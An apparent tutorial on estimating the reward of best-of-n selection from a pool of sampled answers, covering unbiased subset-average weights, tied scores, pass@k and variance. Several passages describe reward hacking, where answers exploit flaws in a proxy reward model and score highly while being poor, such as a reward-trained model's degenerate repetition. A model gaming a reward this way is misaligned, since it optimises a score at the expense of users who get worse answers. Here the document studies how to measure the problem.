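# Estimating the Reward of Best-of-n Selection: Unbiased Estimators and Resampling

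## Best-of-n selection and the quantity to be estimated

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model generates n answers to one prompt, a separate scoring model rates each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The procedure is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It takes more computation because the model generates n answers for every reply instead of one.

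OpenAI used best-of-n selection with WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to search the web and write answers with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) includes an answer to a question from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" about why people treat certain words as "bad" and keep them out of social settings. The model browsed and answered 64 separate times, a reward model scored the answers, and the paper shows the one with the highest score. Over many such questions, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

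A reward model is a language model retrained to output a number instead of text. Nakano and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 comparisons in which a person marked the better of two answers. They scaled the scores so that a one-point gap means about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Because the score is an imperfect prediction of human preference, we need to distinguish two kinds of reward. The proxy reward is the score used to pick the winner. The gold reward is the score that stands for what one actually cares about, and it is used to evaluate the winner but not to choose it.

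Ideally, the gold reward would be a careful human judgment of every answer, but that costs too much, so experimenters use a cheaper substitute. Nakano and colleagues trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate part of their data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, using its labels to train the smaller proxy models and its scores to judge the selected answers. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a paper on reward models for questions about images, uses a score from GPT-4o. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use correctness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A reward is called "gold" because of its role in the experiment, and it may still be inaccurate. Nakano and colleagues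 expected their validation model to overrate the selected answers once n grew large enough.

Much of the interest in measuring best-of-n comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI recommends best-of-n for studying it because the method performs reliably and is easy to analyse. Its only parameter is n. At n = 1 the proxy reward has no influence, and each increase in n moves the winner further towards the top of the proxy's range. If all the answers the model could give are ranked by proxy reward, the winner of n draws stands on average n/(n+1) of the way up, a formula that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses as its theoretical curve. That is the 80th percentile for n = 4 and above the 98th for n = 64. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out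 that about half of all winners at n = 64 come from the top one percent. A reward-model flaw confined to that one percent would hardly show in an ordinary accuracy test, but it could still spoil about half the replies.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a bad answer with a high proxy reward. A model was asked to name a company that gives back to its community, and its answer degenerated into long repetitions of "ensure quality and quality". The proxy reward was 7.1 and the gold reward was −0.9. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the example is more extreme than what best-of-n would usually select, but the kind of error is the same.

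Whether the gold reward falls as n rises depends on where the proxy's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that exceeds the gold reward by the same constant for every answer, which still selects the best answer every time even though all its scores are wrong. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways the gold reward can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A fall under stronger selection is usually called overoptimization. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to predict which pattern will occur, so the gold reward has to be measured as n changes.

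### The targets

Fix one prompt x. Let $A_1,\dots,A_n$ be n independent answers from the model, and write $p(a)$ for the proxy reward of an answer and $g(a)$ for its gold reward. The winner is the answer with the highest proxy reward,

$$W_n = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a\in\{A_1,\dots,A_n\}} p(a),$$

with a random choice among the top answers if several tie. The gold target for this prompt is the expected gold reward of the winner:

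$$G_n(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(W_n)\right].$$

The expectation is the average one would reach by drawing n new answers and selecting among them again and again, without end. The matching proxy target puts p in the place of g, and because the winner is by definition the answer with the highest p, it simplifies:

$$P_n(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(W_n)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le n} p(A_i)\right].$$

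At n = 1, $G_n(x)$ is the model's average gold reward on the prompt and $P_n(x)$ is its average proxy reward. $G_n(x)$ can fall as n grows, but $P_n(x)$ cannot, because an extra answer can only raise the maximum proxy reward or leave it unchanged.

An experiment normally reports averages over prompts,

$$\bar G_n = \mathbb{E}_x\left[G_n(x)\right], \qquad \bar P_n = \mathbb{E}_x\left[P_n(x)\right],$$

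where x comes from some distribution of prompts. Nakano and colleagues define their gold target in this way, first for one question and then as an average over questions. Yang and colleagues cover both targets with a single formula, in which the evaluating reward may be either the proxy or the gold.

The gold target is the gold score of the proxy's winner. The highest gold score among the n answers is something else, and people do confuse the two. Suppose WebGPT had written four answers to the question about bad words, with these scores (the numbers are invented):

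| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Best-of-4 returns C. This run contributes 2.1 to the proxy average and 0.6 to the gold average. The best answer by gold reward is B, at 1.4, and the procedure throws it away. Only a perfect selector, one with access to the gold rewards themselves, would return B, and its expected result is

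$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le n} g(A_i)\right] \ \ge\ G_n(x).$$

The two sides are equal if the proxy ranks all answers exactly as the gold reward does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a reward model is optimal for best-of-n. The perfect selector's result is an expected maximum, so it cannot fall as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that it grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\log n}$ when gold rewards are normally distributed with mean zero. Plotting this maximum by mistake in place of $G_n$ would therefore hide any overoptimization, however bad the proxy.

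The wording in the literature makes this mistake easy. Gao and colleagues describe one way of estimating the curves as averaging "the maximum gold and proxy RM scores" (RM stands for reward model). Taken literally, the maximum gold score is what a perfect selector would achieve. The estimator they used, which comes from an appendix to the WebGPT paper, instead takes the gold score of the sample that the proxy RM scores highest.

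In practice the gap can be wide. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Choosing by those scores captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice, even though the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole data set. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, some of which drew weaker answers from every candidate. Selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct score values, so two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, and when answers tie for the highest score, the choice between them is random.

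Even a perfect selector sometimes adds little. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), one would have added about three percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because in 88% of cases all five sampled answers gave the same option letter.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

A language model can give too many different answers to list, so one has to estimate $G_n(x)$ from a finite sample. An estimator is a rule that turns the sampled answers into an estimate of $G_n(x)$, which varies from sample to sample. The bias is the average estimate over many samples minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The mean squared error is their average squared distance from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

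Suppose the true value is 0.60. An unbiased method returns 0.40 half the time and 0.80 half the time. Its estimates average 0.60, so the bias is zero, and the variance and mean squared error are both 0.04. A biased method returns 0.50 or 0.60 with equal probability. Its estimates average 0.55, so the bias is −0.05, the variance is 0.0025, and the mean squared error is (−0.05)² + 0.0025 = 0.005. For a single prompt, the biased method is better because its mean squared error is one eighth as large.

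Averaging over prompts can reverse this. If each method's errors are independent across 100 prompts, with the same bias and variance on every prompt, averaging divides the variance by 100 but leaves the bias unchanged. The unbiased method then has a mean squared error of 0.0004, while the biased method has 0.000025 + 0.0025 = 0.002525, about six times as much. With these numbers, the two methods have equal mean squared error at 15 prompts. Yang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts and Schweisthal and colleagues over 1,319. At that scale, a small bias in the same direction on every prompt can easily add more error than a much larger random error on each prompt.

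An unbiased estimator is not always best. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies a judge whose scores vary randomly between calls, and gives a case where a simple biased estimator has a lower mean squared error than every unbiased one. When choosing an estimator, the size of its bias and the number of prompts the experiment averages over both matter.

### The procedures

Most of the procedures in use draw on a pool of N answers that the experimenter samples once for each prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest. Only the fresh-sample estimate does not use a pool.

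- The fresh-sample estimate comes from running best-of-n many times, with n new answers each time, and averaging the winners' rewards.
- With disjoint blocks, one cuts the pool into groups of n that share no answers and averages the rewards of the groups' winners.
- Random resampling with replacement means drawing n answers from the pool many times, putting each answer back before the next draw so that it can turn up twice, and averaging the winners' rewards.
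- Random resampling without replacement differs only in that the n answers within one draw are always different members of the pool.
- The subset average is the mean of the winner's reward over every possible set of n different members of the pool, which a short formula delivers without listing the sets.

A weakness of disjoint blocks is that the estimate depends on the arbitrary order of the pool. With the four invented answers above and n = 2, the blocks AB and CD have the winners A and C and give a gold estimate of 0.75. The blocks AC and BD have the winners C and B and give 1.0, although the answers and scores are the same.

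The original papers use the word "naive" for two different estimators. In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues use "naive Monte Carlo estimator" for fresh sampling, and OpenAI's post uses "the naive approach" in the same sense. Nakano and colleagues object that fresh sampling wastes answers, because each run consumes n of them and contributes nothing to the estimate for any other n. A single run at every n from 1 to 64 already takes 2,080 answers. A year later, Gao and colleagues use "naive estimator" for random resampling with replacement. Both papers recommend the subset average as the improvement, but its advantage is different in each case. Compared with fresh sampling, it saves sampled answers. Resampling with replacement can use the same pool of answers, so the subset average improves on it by removing the random error of the draws and the bias that arises when one answer fills two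 of the n places.

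## Averaging over every subset of the pool

Any n answers from a pool of N answers to one prompt could have formed a best-of-n run. The subset average of Nakano and colleagues uses all of these possible runs.

The number of different sets of n answers in a pool of N is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{N}{n} = \frac{N!}{n!\,(N-n)!},$$

which is 10 for pairs from a pool of five. Number the answers $A_1,\dots,A_N$ in the order in which the model produced them. For a set I of n of these numbers, let $W_I$ be the answer with the highest proxy reward among those in I. The subset average is

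$$\hat G_n = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{n}}\sum_{|I|=n} g(W_I).$$

The four invented answers to the question about bad words make six pairs. C has the highest proxy reward and wins the three pairs that contain it, A wins against B and D, and B wins against D. The estimate for n = 2 is therefore (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 + 1.4)/6 = 0.83. Disjoint blocks gave 0.75 or 1.0 for the same answers, depending on their order. The third way to split the pool into two pairs, AD and BC, gives 0.75, and the mean of the three results is again 0.83. The subset average therefore equals the disjoint-block estimate averaged over every order of the pool. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, makes a similar point about its training estimators. Averaging over more random partitions of a batch should approach the precision of using all subsets, but going through every partition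 is intractable, while a formula covers them all with little computation.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Choose one set I before looking at any scores, for example the first n answers. These are n independent answers from the model, so picking the one with the highest proxy reward is a genuine best-of-n run, and its expected gold reward is $G_n(x)$. The same holds for every other set of n answers. By linearity of expectation, the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. Hence

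$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat G_n\right] = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{n}}\sum_{|I|=n}\mathbb{E}\left[g(W_I)\right] = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{n}}\cdot\binom{N}{n}\cdot G_n(x) = G_n(x).$$

The sets overlap heavily. In a pool of five, any two different sets of four share three answers, so the same answer often wins both. The overlap limits the estimate's precision but does not bias it.

The same argument with p in place of g gives an unbiased estimate of the proxy target $P_n(x)$. If the experimenter also draws the prompts at random, the mean of the estimates over prompts is unbiased for $\bar G_n$. Statisticians call this kind of average, over all subsets of a sample, a U-statistic (the U stands for "unbiased"). The general theory goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

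The proof assumes that the experimenter fixed N in advance. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and someone estimating that rate stops after the first correct answer or after two answers, whichever comes first. Half of the pools contain one correct answer and give an estimate of 1. A quarter contain a wrong answer followed by a correct one and give 0.5, and the remaining quarter contain two wrong answers and give 0. The average estimate is 0.625, although the true rate is 0.5.

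The answers in the pool must also come from the process whose best-of-n reward we want to estimate. For example, Shah and Li note that a pool with four answers from each of two models differs from a pool of eight answers from a single model. Removing duplicates also distorts the pool. If the model writes the same answer three times, those are three draws, and deleting two of them makes the answer look rarer than it is.

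### From subsets to weights

Listing every set is practical only for small pools, because a pool of 64 answers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets of 32. Sorting the answers removes the need to list the sets.

Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst to best and call the sorted answers $S_1,\dots,S_N$, so that i = 1 is the worst. Assume for now that no two answers have the same proxy reward. For $S_i$ to win a set, the set must contain $S_i$, and its other n − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ ways to choose those members, so $S_i$ wins exactly that many sets. Its gold reward appears that many times in the sum, and collecting equal terms gives

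$$\hat G_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} w_i\, g(S_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The sum starts at i = n because the n − 1 lowest-ranked answers can never be the best in a set of n. Any set of n answers that includes one of them also includes a better answer.

The weights sum to 1, since every set has exactly one winner and the numbers of sets won must add up to the number of sets. The algebra confirms it. Pascal's rule says that $\binom{i-1}{n-1} = \binom{i}{n} - \binom{i-1}{n}$, so when one adds these terms from i = n to i = N, everything cancels except the last $\binom{i}{n}$ and the first $\binom{i-1}{n}$:

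$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\binom{i-1}{n-1} = \binom{N}{n} - \binom{n-1}{n} = \binom{N}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that there is no way to choose n things from n − 1. The result is the hockey-stick identity, named for the shape its terms make in Pascal's triangle, and OpenAI points out in its post that the estimator amounts to a proof of it. Because the weights are never negative and sum to 1, the estimate is a weighted average of gold rewards from the pool, so it cannot be above the best of them or below the worst.

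### Five answers worked in full

For example, a pool might contain five answers with proxy rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gold rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. Both rewards rank the first four answers in the same order, but the answer with the highest proxy reward has the second-lowest gold reward.

For n = 2 there are ten pairs. The answer with proxy reward 1 wins none of them, and the others win one, two, three and four pairs. The gold estimate is

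$$\frac{1\times 0.4 + 2\times 0.7 + 3\times 0.9 + 4\times 0.3}{10} = \frac{5.7}{10} = 0.57.$$

For n = 3 there are again ten sets. The answer with proxy reward 3 can win only together with the two below it, which is one set. The next answer wins three sets, and the top answer wins six. This gives (0.7 + 3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3)/10 = 0.52. For n = 4 there are five sets, of which the top answer wins four and the second-best wins the one set that leaves the top answer out, so the estimate is (0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.42. The full set of weights and estimates is:

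| n | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Gold estimate | Proxy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 5 |

At n = 1 all weights are equal and the estimate is the plain mean of the pool. As n grows, weight moves towards the top rank. The gold estimate first rises, because the weak answers at the bottom drop out, and then falls as the weight concentrates on the top answer. At n = 5 the only subset is the whole pool, so the estimate is the gold reward of the top-ranked answer. It is still unbiased, but no more precise than one fresh best-of-5 run.

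The proxy rewards here equal the ranks, so each entry in the proxy column is the winner's average rank, n(N+1)/(n+1), or 6n/(n+1) for this pool. Dividing this by N + 1 gives n/(n+1), the winner's average position given earlier.

For best-of-n by proxy, the code has to sort the pool by proxy reward and reorder the gold rewards to match. The short function that Walder and Karkhanis publish instead takes one list of rewards, sorts it and applies the weights. This is correct in their setting, where the same reward is used to select the winner and to score it. Given the gold rewards of this pool, however, the function returns 0.50, 0.68, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.90, which are the estimates for a perfect selector. These rise at every step, while the estimates for best-of-n by proxy fall after n = 2.

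### Computing the weights

The answers to each prompt need sorting only once, because their order does not depend on n. If there are no ties, the weights do not depend on the scores, so the same table of weights works for every prompt with the same pool size.

The easiest way to compute the weights is to start from the top. The best answer wins every set that contains it, and a random set of n answers contains it with probability n/N, so $w_N = n/N$. Dividing one binomial coefficient by the next gives the step down to each lower rank:

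$$w_{i-1} = w_i\cdot\frac{i-n}{i-1}.$$

For n = 3 in the pool of five, the top weight is 3/5 = 0.6. The next weights are 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3, 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and 0.1 × 0/2 = 0, as in the table. Shah and Li recommend this recursion because it avoids computing large binomial coefficients.

The binomial coefficients can be too large for standard double-precision arithmetic, which cannot hold numbers above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The largest coefficient for N = 1,030 is about 2.9 × 10³⁰⁸. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For a pool of that size, the number of possible subsets of size n exceeds this limit once n reaches 128, although the weights all lie between 0 and 1.

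There are two other ways round the problem. One is to work with logarithms. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(m+1) = m!, and most numerical libraries can compute its logarithm directly. The weight is then the exponential of

$$\ln w_i = \ln n + \ln\Gamma(i) + \ln\Gamma(N-n+1) - \ln\Gamma(i-n+1) - \ln\Gamma(N+1)$$

for i ≥ n. The subtractions cost some accuracy, because the logarithms are large and nearly cancel, but for N = 12,500 about ten correct digits remain. The other way is to cancel the common factors by hand, which leaves the product that Walder and Karkhanis use:

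$$w_i = \frac{n}{N-n+1}\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{i-j}{N-j+1}.$$

Every factor in the product is below 1, so nothing overflows. For low ranks the result may round to zero, which is harmless because those weights are negligible.

Formulas like these are easy to get slightly wrong. In a footnote, Walder and Karkhanis thank a reader at Tsinghua University for correcting errors in this equation. Three checks catch most mistakes: the weights must sum to 1, the estimate at n = 1 must equal the pool's mean, and the estimate at n = N must equal the gold reward of the answer the proxy scores highest. The last check also catches a list sorted from best to worst, which would give 0.2 for the five-answer pool instead of 0.3. Notation varies between papers. Walder and Karkhanis write n for the pool size and k for the subset size, while Shah and Li write M and N.

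The arithmetic takes very little computation compared with the sampling. Even at N = 12,500, computing the estimate for every n takes about 78 million multiplications per prompt, which a laptop can finish in seconds. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score their answers.

### Tied proxy scores

So far, no two answers have had the same proxy reward. But ties are common when a judge returns few distinct scores, as in Landesberg's experiment. Because best-of-n chooses at random among tied answers, the estimator has to give them the same weight.

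To do this, average the weights within each block of tied answers. If a block occupies ranks a to b, a random order within the block would put each member at each of those ranks equally often. Each member therefore gets the mean of the block's weights. Pascal's rule again shortens the sum:

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{b-a+1}\cdot\frac{\binom{b}{n}-\binom{a-1}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The second fraction is the probability that the block's score is the highest in a random set. Tied answers have the same proxy reward, so the proxy estimate does not depend on how they share the weight and needs no such correction.

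Suppose the top two answers in the five-answer pool, with gold rewards 0.9 and 0.3, both had a proxy reward of 5. At n = 2 their weights are 0.3 and 0.4, so each gets 0.35 and the gold estimate is 0.60. A program that skips this step usually relies on a stable sort, one that leaves tied items in the order in which they stood in the file. The answer that comes later in the file then takes the higher rank and the larger weight. The estimates are:

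| n | Averaged weights | Stable sort, 0.9 listed first | Stable sort, 0.3 listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The gold estimate stays near 0.60 from n = 2 onwards with averaged weights. A stable sort makes it either fall to 0.30 or rise to 0.90, depending only on which of two equally scored answers comes first in the file.

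The harm this does depends on how the file was ordered. If the answers are independent and remain in the order the model produced them, their order is unrelated to quality. The stable sort then breaks ties arbitrarily, which leaves the estimate unbiased but adds random error that averaging would remove. If someone has rearranged the file, the error can be systematic. For example, if the file lists correct answers before wrong ones, the sort puts the wrong ones at the top of every tied block, and the estimate is too low for every n above 1. Shah and Li warn about the same problem for candidates that differ in their true average score.

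The extreme case is a judge that gives every answer the same score. With averaged weights, each answer gets 1/N, so the gold estimate is 0.50 at every n. A stable sort that leaves the five answers in their original order instead gives 0.50, 0.57, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.30 for n = 1 to 5. This looks like overoptimization, but the changes come only from the order of the answers.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and pass@k

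For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct, for example by running unit tests on code. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the same check is used both to select an answer and to score it. Best-of-k then succeeds whenever at least one of the k answers is correct. Researchers call the probability of success pass@k.

If c of the N answers in the pool are correct, a set of k answers fails only when all its members come from the N − c wrong ones. There are $\binom{N-c}{k}$ such sets, so the subset average becomes

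$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The rank weights give the same result, since the correct answers occupy the top c ranks and their weights add up to this amount. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced the formula, which has become the usual way to report pass@k. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/N)^k is biased.

A small example illustrates that the estimator is unbiased. Suppose the model is right half the time, N = 3 and k = 2. The true value is then 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. With probability 1/8 the pool contains no correct answer, and the estimate is 0. With probability 3/8 it contains one correct answer, and the estimate is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. With probability 1/2 it contains two or three correct answers, and the estimate is 1 because every pair includes a correct one. The average estimate is 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/2 = 0.75, which equals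 the true value even though no single pool gives 0.75.

When a separate proxy picks the winner, pass@k no longer measures best-of-n, even if the gold reward is binary. Suppose that only the answers at proxy ranks 3 and 4 in the five-answer pool are correct. For k = 1 to 5, pass@k is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1. The success rate of best-of-n by proxy is the sum of the weights at ranks 3 and 4, which is 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for n = 1 to 5. It falls to 0 at n = 5 because the proxy then always picks the answer at rank 5, which is wrong, even though the pool contains two correct answers.

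Recent work also uses these weights in training. Walder and Karkhanis derive them for max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers, which extends pass@k to graded rewards. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) likewise averages the maximum over all subsets of a batch. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains for pass@k with a closely related ratio of binomial coefficients.

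### Why n cannot exceed the size of the pool

The formula fails for n > N because a pool of N answers has no subsets of size n. No other rule can give an unbiased estimate of best-of-10 from five answers either, and right-or-wrong rewards are enough to prove it.

Let q be the probability that one answer is correct, and let T be any rule that turns N right-or-wrong results into a number. A particular sequence of results with c correct answers has probability $q^c(1-q)^{N-c}$. The expectation of T is therefore

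$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}^N} T(y)\, q^{c(y)}(1-q)^{N-c(y)},$$

where y runs over the possible sequences and c(y) counts the correct answers in y. Each term multiplies N factors of q or 1 − q, so the whole sum is a polynomial in q with no power higher than N. The target, pass@k, equals $1-(1-q)^k$, which is a polynomial of degree exactly k. For T to be unbiased, the two must agree for every q between 0 and 1. Polynomials that agree at infinitely many points are identical, so k cannot exceed N.

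Walder and Karkhanis obtain this limit from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950. By that theorem, a function of q has an unbiased estimator from N such draws exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most N. Resampling the pool at random does not avoid the limit, because averaging an estimator over its own random choices gives a fixed function of the pool, to which the same argument applies. Shah and Li use the same averaging step in a related proof about noisy scores. Since pass@k is a special case of best-of-n, no unbiased estimator of best-of-n works for every model and every pair of rewards when n > N.

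Suppose k = 2 and the pool holds a single answer. A rule can assign one number to a wrong answer and another to a correct one, so its expectation is linear in q and cannot equal the target, 2q − q², for every q. Even the best-fitting line is off by 0.125 at some values of q.

The result rules out exact unbiasedness, but the unavoidable bias can be small when k is only slightly larger than N. For N = 5 and k = 6, one rule has a bias of at most 0.0005. However, it gives an estimate of 119% when one of the five answers is correct, so it is of little use for a single pool.

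When n is much larger than N, best-of-n may select kinds of answers that the pool doesn't contain. Suppose one answer in a hundred exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the highest proxy reward but a very low gold reward. A pool of five misses this kind of answer 95% of the time, while best-of-100 selects it 63% of the time. A typical pool of five therefore can't distinguish this model from one that never exploits the flaw. Any estimate for n > N is an extrapolation that needs a model of the rewards of unsampled answers, such as a fitted curve or an assumed distribution.

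## How much precision the subset average gains

Fresh sampling, disjoint blocks, random subsets without replacement and the subset average are all unbiased, so they differ only in variance. A fair comparison gives each of them the same N sampled answers to one prompt. Suppose for simplicity that n divides N. Fresh sampling then allows N/n independent runs of best-of-n, and cutting a pool into disjoint blocks amounts to the same thing. If $\zeta_n$ is the variance of the winner's gold reward in a single run, both have the variance

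$$\frac{n}{N}\,\zeta_n.$$

In *Lecture 25* of a course on statistical theory, Rinaldo and Mesner (2016) call blocks the "naive approach", which gives "naive" a third meaning.

### Variance and the overlap between subsets

Unlike the winners of disjoint blocks, the winners of overlapping subsets are not independent. Let $\zeta_c$ be the covariance between the winners' gold rewards when two sets of n answers have c answers in common. Then $\zeta_0$ is zero, and $\zeta_n$ is the variance of a single run. Ferguson (2005) proves in *U-Statistics* that $\zeta_c$ never decreases as c grows. He also shows that it can be computed as the variance of the winner's expected reward given c of the n answers, where the expectation is over the other n − c.

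The variance of an average is the mean covariance over all pairs of its terms, counting each term paired with itself. For the subset average we therefore need to know how often two randomly chosen subsets share c answers, which is a matter of counting:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n) = \sum_{c=1}^{n}\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{N-n}{n-c}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;\zeta_c.$$

The fraction is the probability of an overlap of exactly c. Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, derived this formula in 1948, along with a lower and an upper limit:

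$$\frac{n^2}{N}\,\zeta_1 \;\le\; \operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n) \;\le\; \frac{n}{N}\,\zeta_n.$$

The upper limit is the variance of disjoint blocks, so the subset average is never less precise than blocks. They are equally precise at N = n, where there is only one subset. Hoeffding also proved that N times the variance of the subset average never rises as the pool grows and tends to $n^2\zeta_1$, so the advantage over blocks starts at zero and grows with more answers. The lower limit is a good approximation only when N is much larger than n, and Rinaldo and Mesner warn that few results exist for the case where n grows along with N. The exact formula holds for every n up to N.

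### A case with exact numbers

Suppose the proxy is also the gold reward, and its values are uniform between 0 and 1. If one answer has reward x and the other n − 1 are random, the expected maximum is $(n-1)/n + x^n/n$. The variance of this expression over x is $\zeta_1$. The same calculation with c fixed answers gives

$$\zeta_c = \frac{c}{(2n+2-c)(n+1)^2}.$$

For c = n this is $n/\big((n+2)(n+1)^2\big)$, the variance of the maximum of n uniform numbers. In a large pool, the variance of blocks divided by that of the subset average is then

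$$\frac{n\,\zeta_n/N}{n^2\zeta_1/N} = \frac{2n+1}{n+2}.$$

The ratio is 1 for n = 1, where both methods average the pool. It is 1.25 for n = 2, 1.5 for n = 4 and 1.95 for n = 64, and it approaches 2 as n grows. At large n, an experimenter using blocks would need almost twice as many answers for the same precision.

The gain is smaller in smaller pools. With four answers and n = 2, two random pairs share both answers with probability 1/6 and one answer with probability 4/6. Since $\zeta_1 = 1/45$ and $\zeta_2 = 1/18$, the subset average has a variance of 0.0241, compared with 0.0278 for the average of two disjoint pairs. For n = 32, the ratio of the disjoint-subset variance to the subset-average variance is 1.46 in a pool of 64 and 1.69 in a pool of 128, and it approaches 1.91 only in much larger pools.

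The gain can exceed a factor of two. For right-or-wrong rewards scored by pass@k, let r be the probability that one answer is wrong. Two sets of k answers with c in common contain 2k − c different answers, so both sets fail with probability $r^{2k-c}$, and the covariance of their scores is $r^{2k-c} - r^{2k}$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same overlap argument for the probability that all k attempts succeed, and notes that the variance formula also applies to pass@k because subtracting an estimate from 1 doesn't change its variance.

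With r = 0.5, N = 20 and k = 10, the block estimate from two blocks has a standard error of 0.022, and the subset average has a standard error of 0.0064. The block estimate would need about twelve times as many pools to be as precise. The true value is 0.999. The block estimate is almost always 1, but in about one pool in 500, one block has no correct answer and the estimate drops to 0.5. The subset average is steadier because, in a pool of 20 with several correct answers, very few subsets of ten contain none of them. The gain disappears when correct answers are rare, because both methods give k/N for a pool with a single correct answer.

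The success rate is not known beforehand, so *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, assumes the rate at which the pass@k estimator has its largest variance. It computes the margin of error for a whole benchmark at that rate and recommends pools of two to four times k. This is cautious in one respect, because the problems in a benchmark will not all have that rate.

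### The noise from random subsets

Random resampling without replacement uses B randomly drawn subsets instead of all of them. *OrderGrad* (2026) proves that this keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as the choice of subsets doesn't depend on the scores.

Once the pool is fixed, the B winners' rewards are independent draws whose mean is the subset average. *Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (2023) uses this observation to split the variance of such estimates into two parts. For best-of-n the split is

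$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_{n,B}) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{B}, \qquad s^2 = \sum_{i=n}^{N} w_i\, g(S_i)^2 - \hat G_n^2,$$

where $\hat G_{n,B}$ is the average over the B draws and $s^2$ is the variance of the winner's reward within the pool. The term $\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_n)$ comes from the limited number of answers, and only more answers can reduce it. The other term comes from drawing subsets instead of using all of them.

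In the five-answer pool at n = 3, the winner has a gold reward of 0.7, 0.9 or 0.3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.52 and the mean square is 0.346, so $s^2 = 0.346 - 0.52^2 = 0.0756$. With B = 100 draws, the added standard error is $\sqrt{0.0756/100}$, or about 0.027. Two people analysing the same five answers with different random seeds could easily report 0.50 and 0.55. The pool has only ten subsets of three, so 100 draws repeat each subset about ten times, but their average still misses the exact one. Reducing the added standard error to 0.001 would take 75,600 draws. The exact sum has three non-zero terms and needs no further answers from the model.

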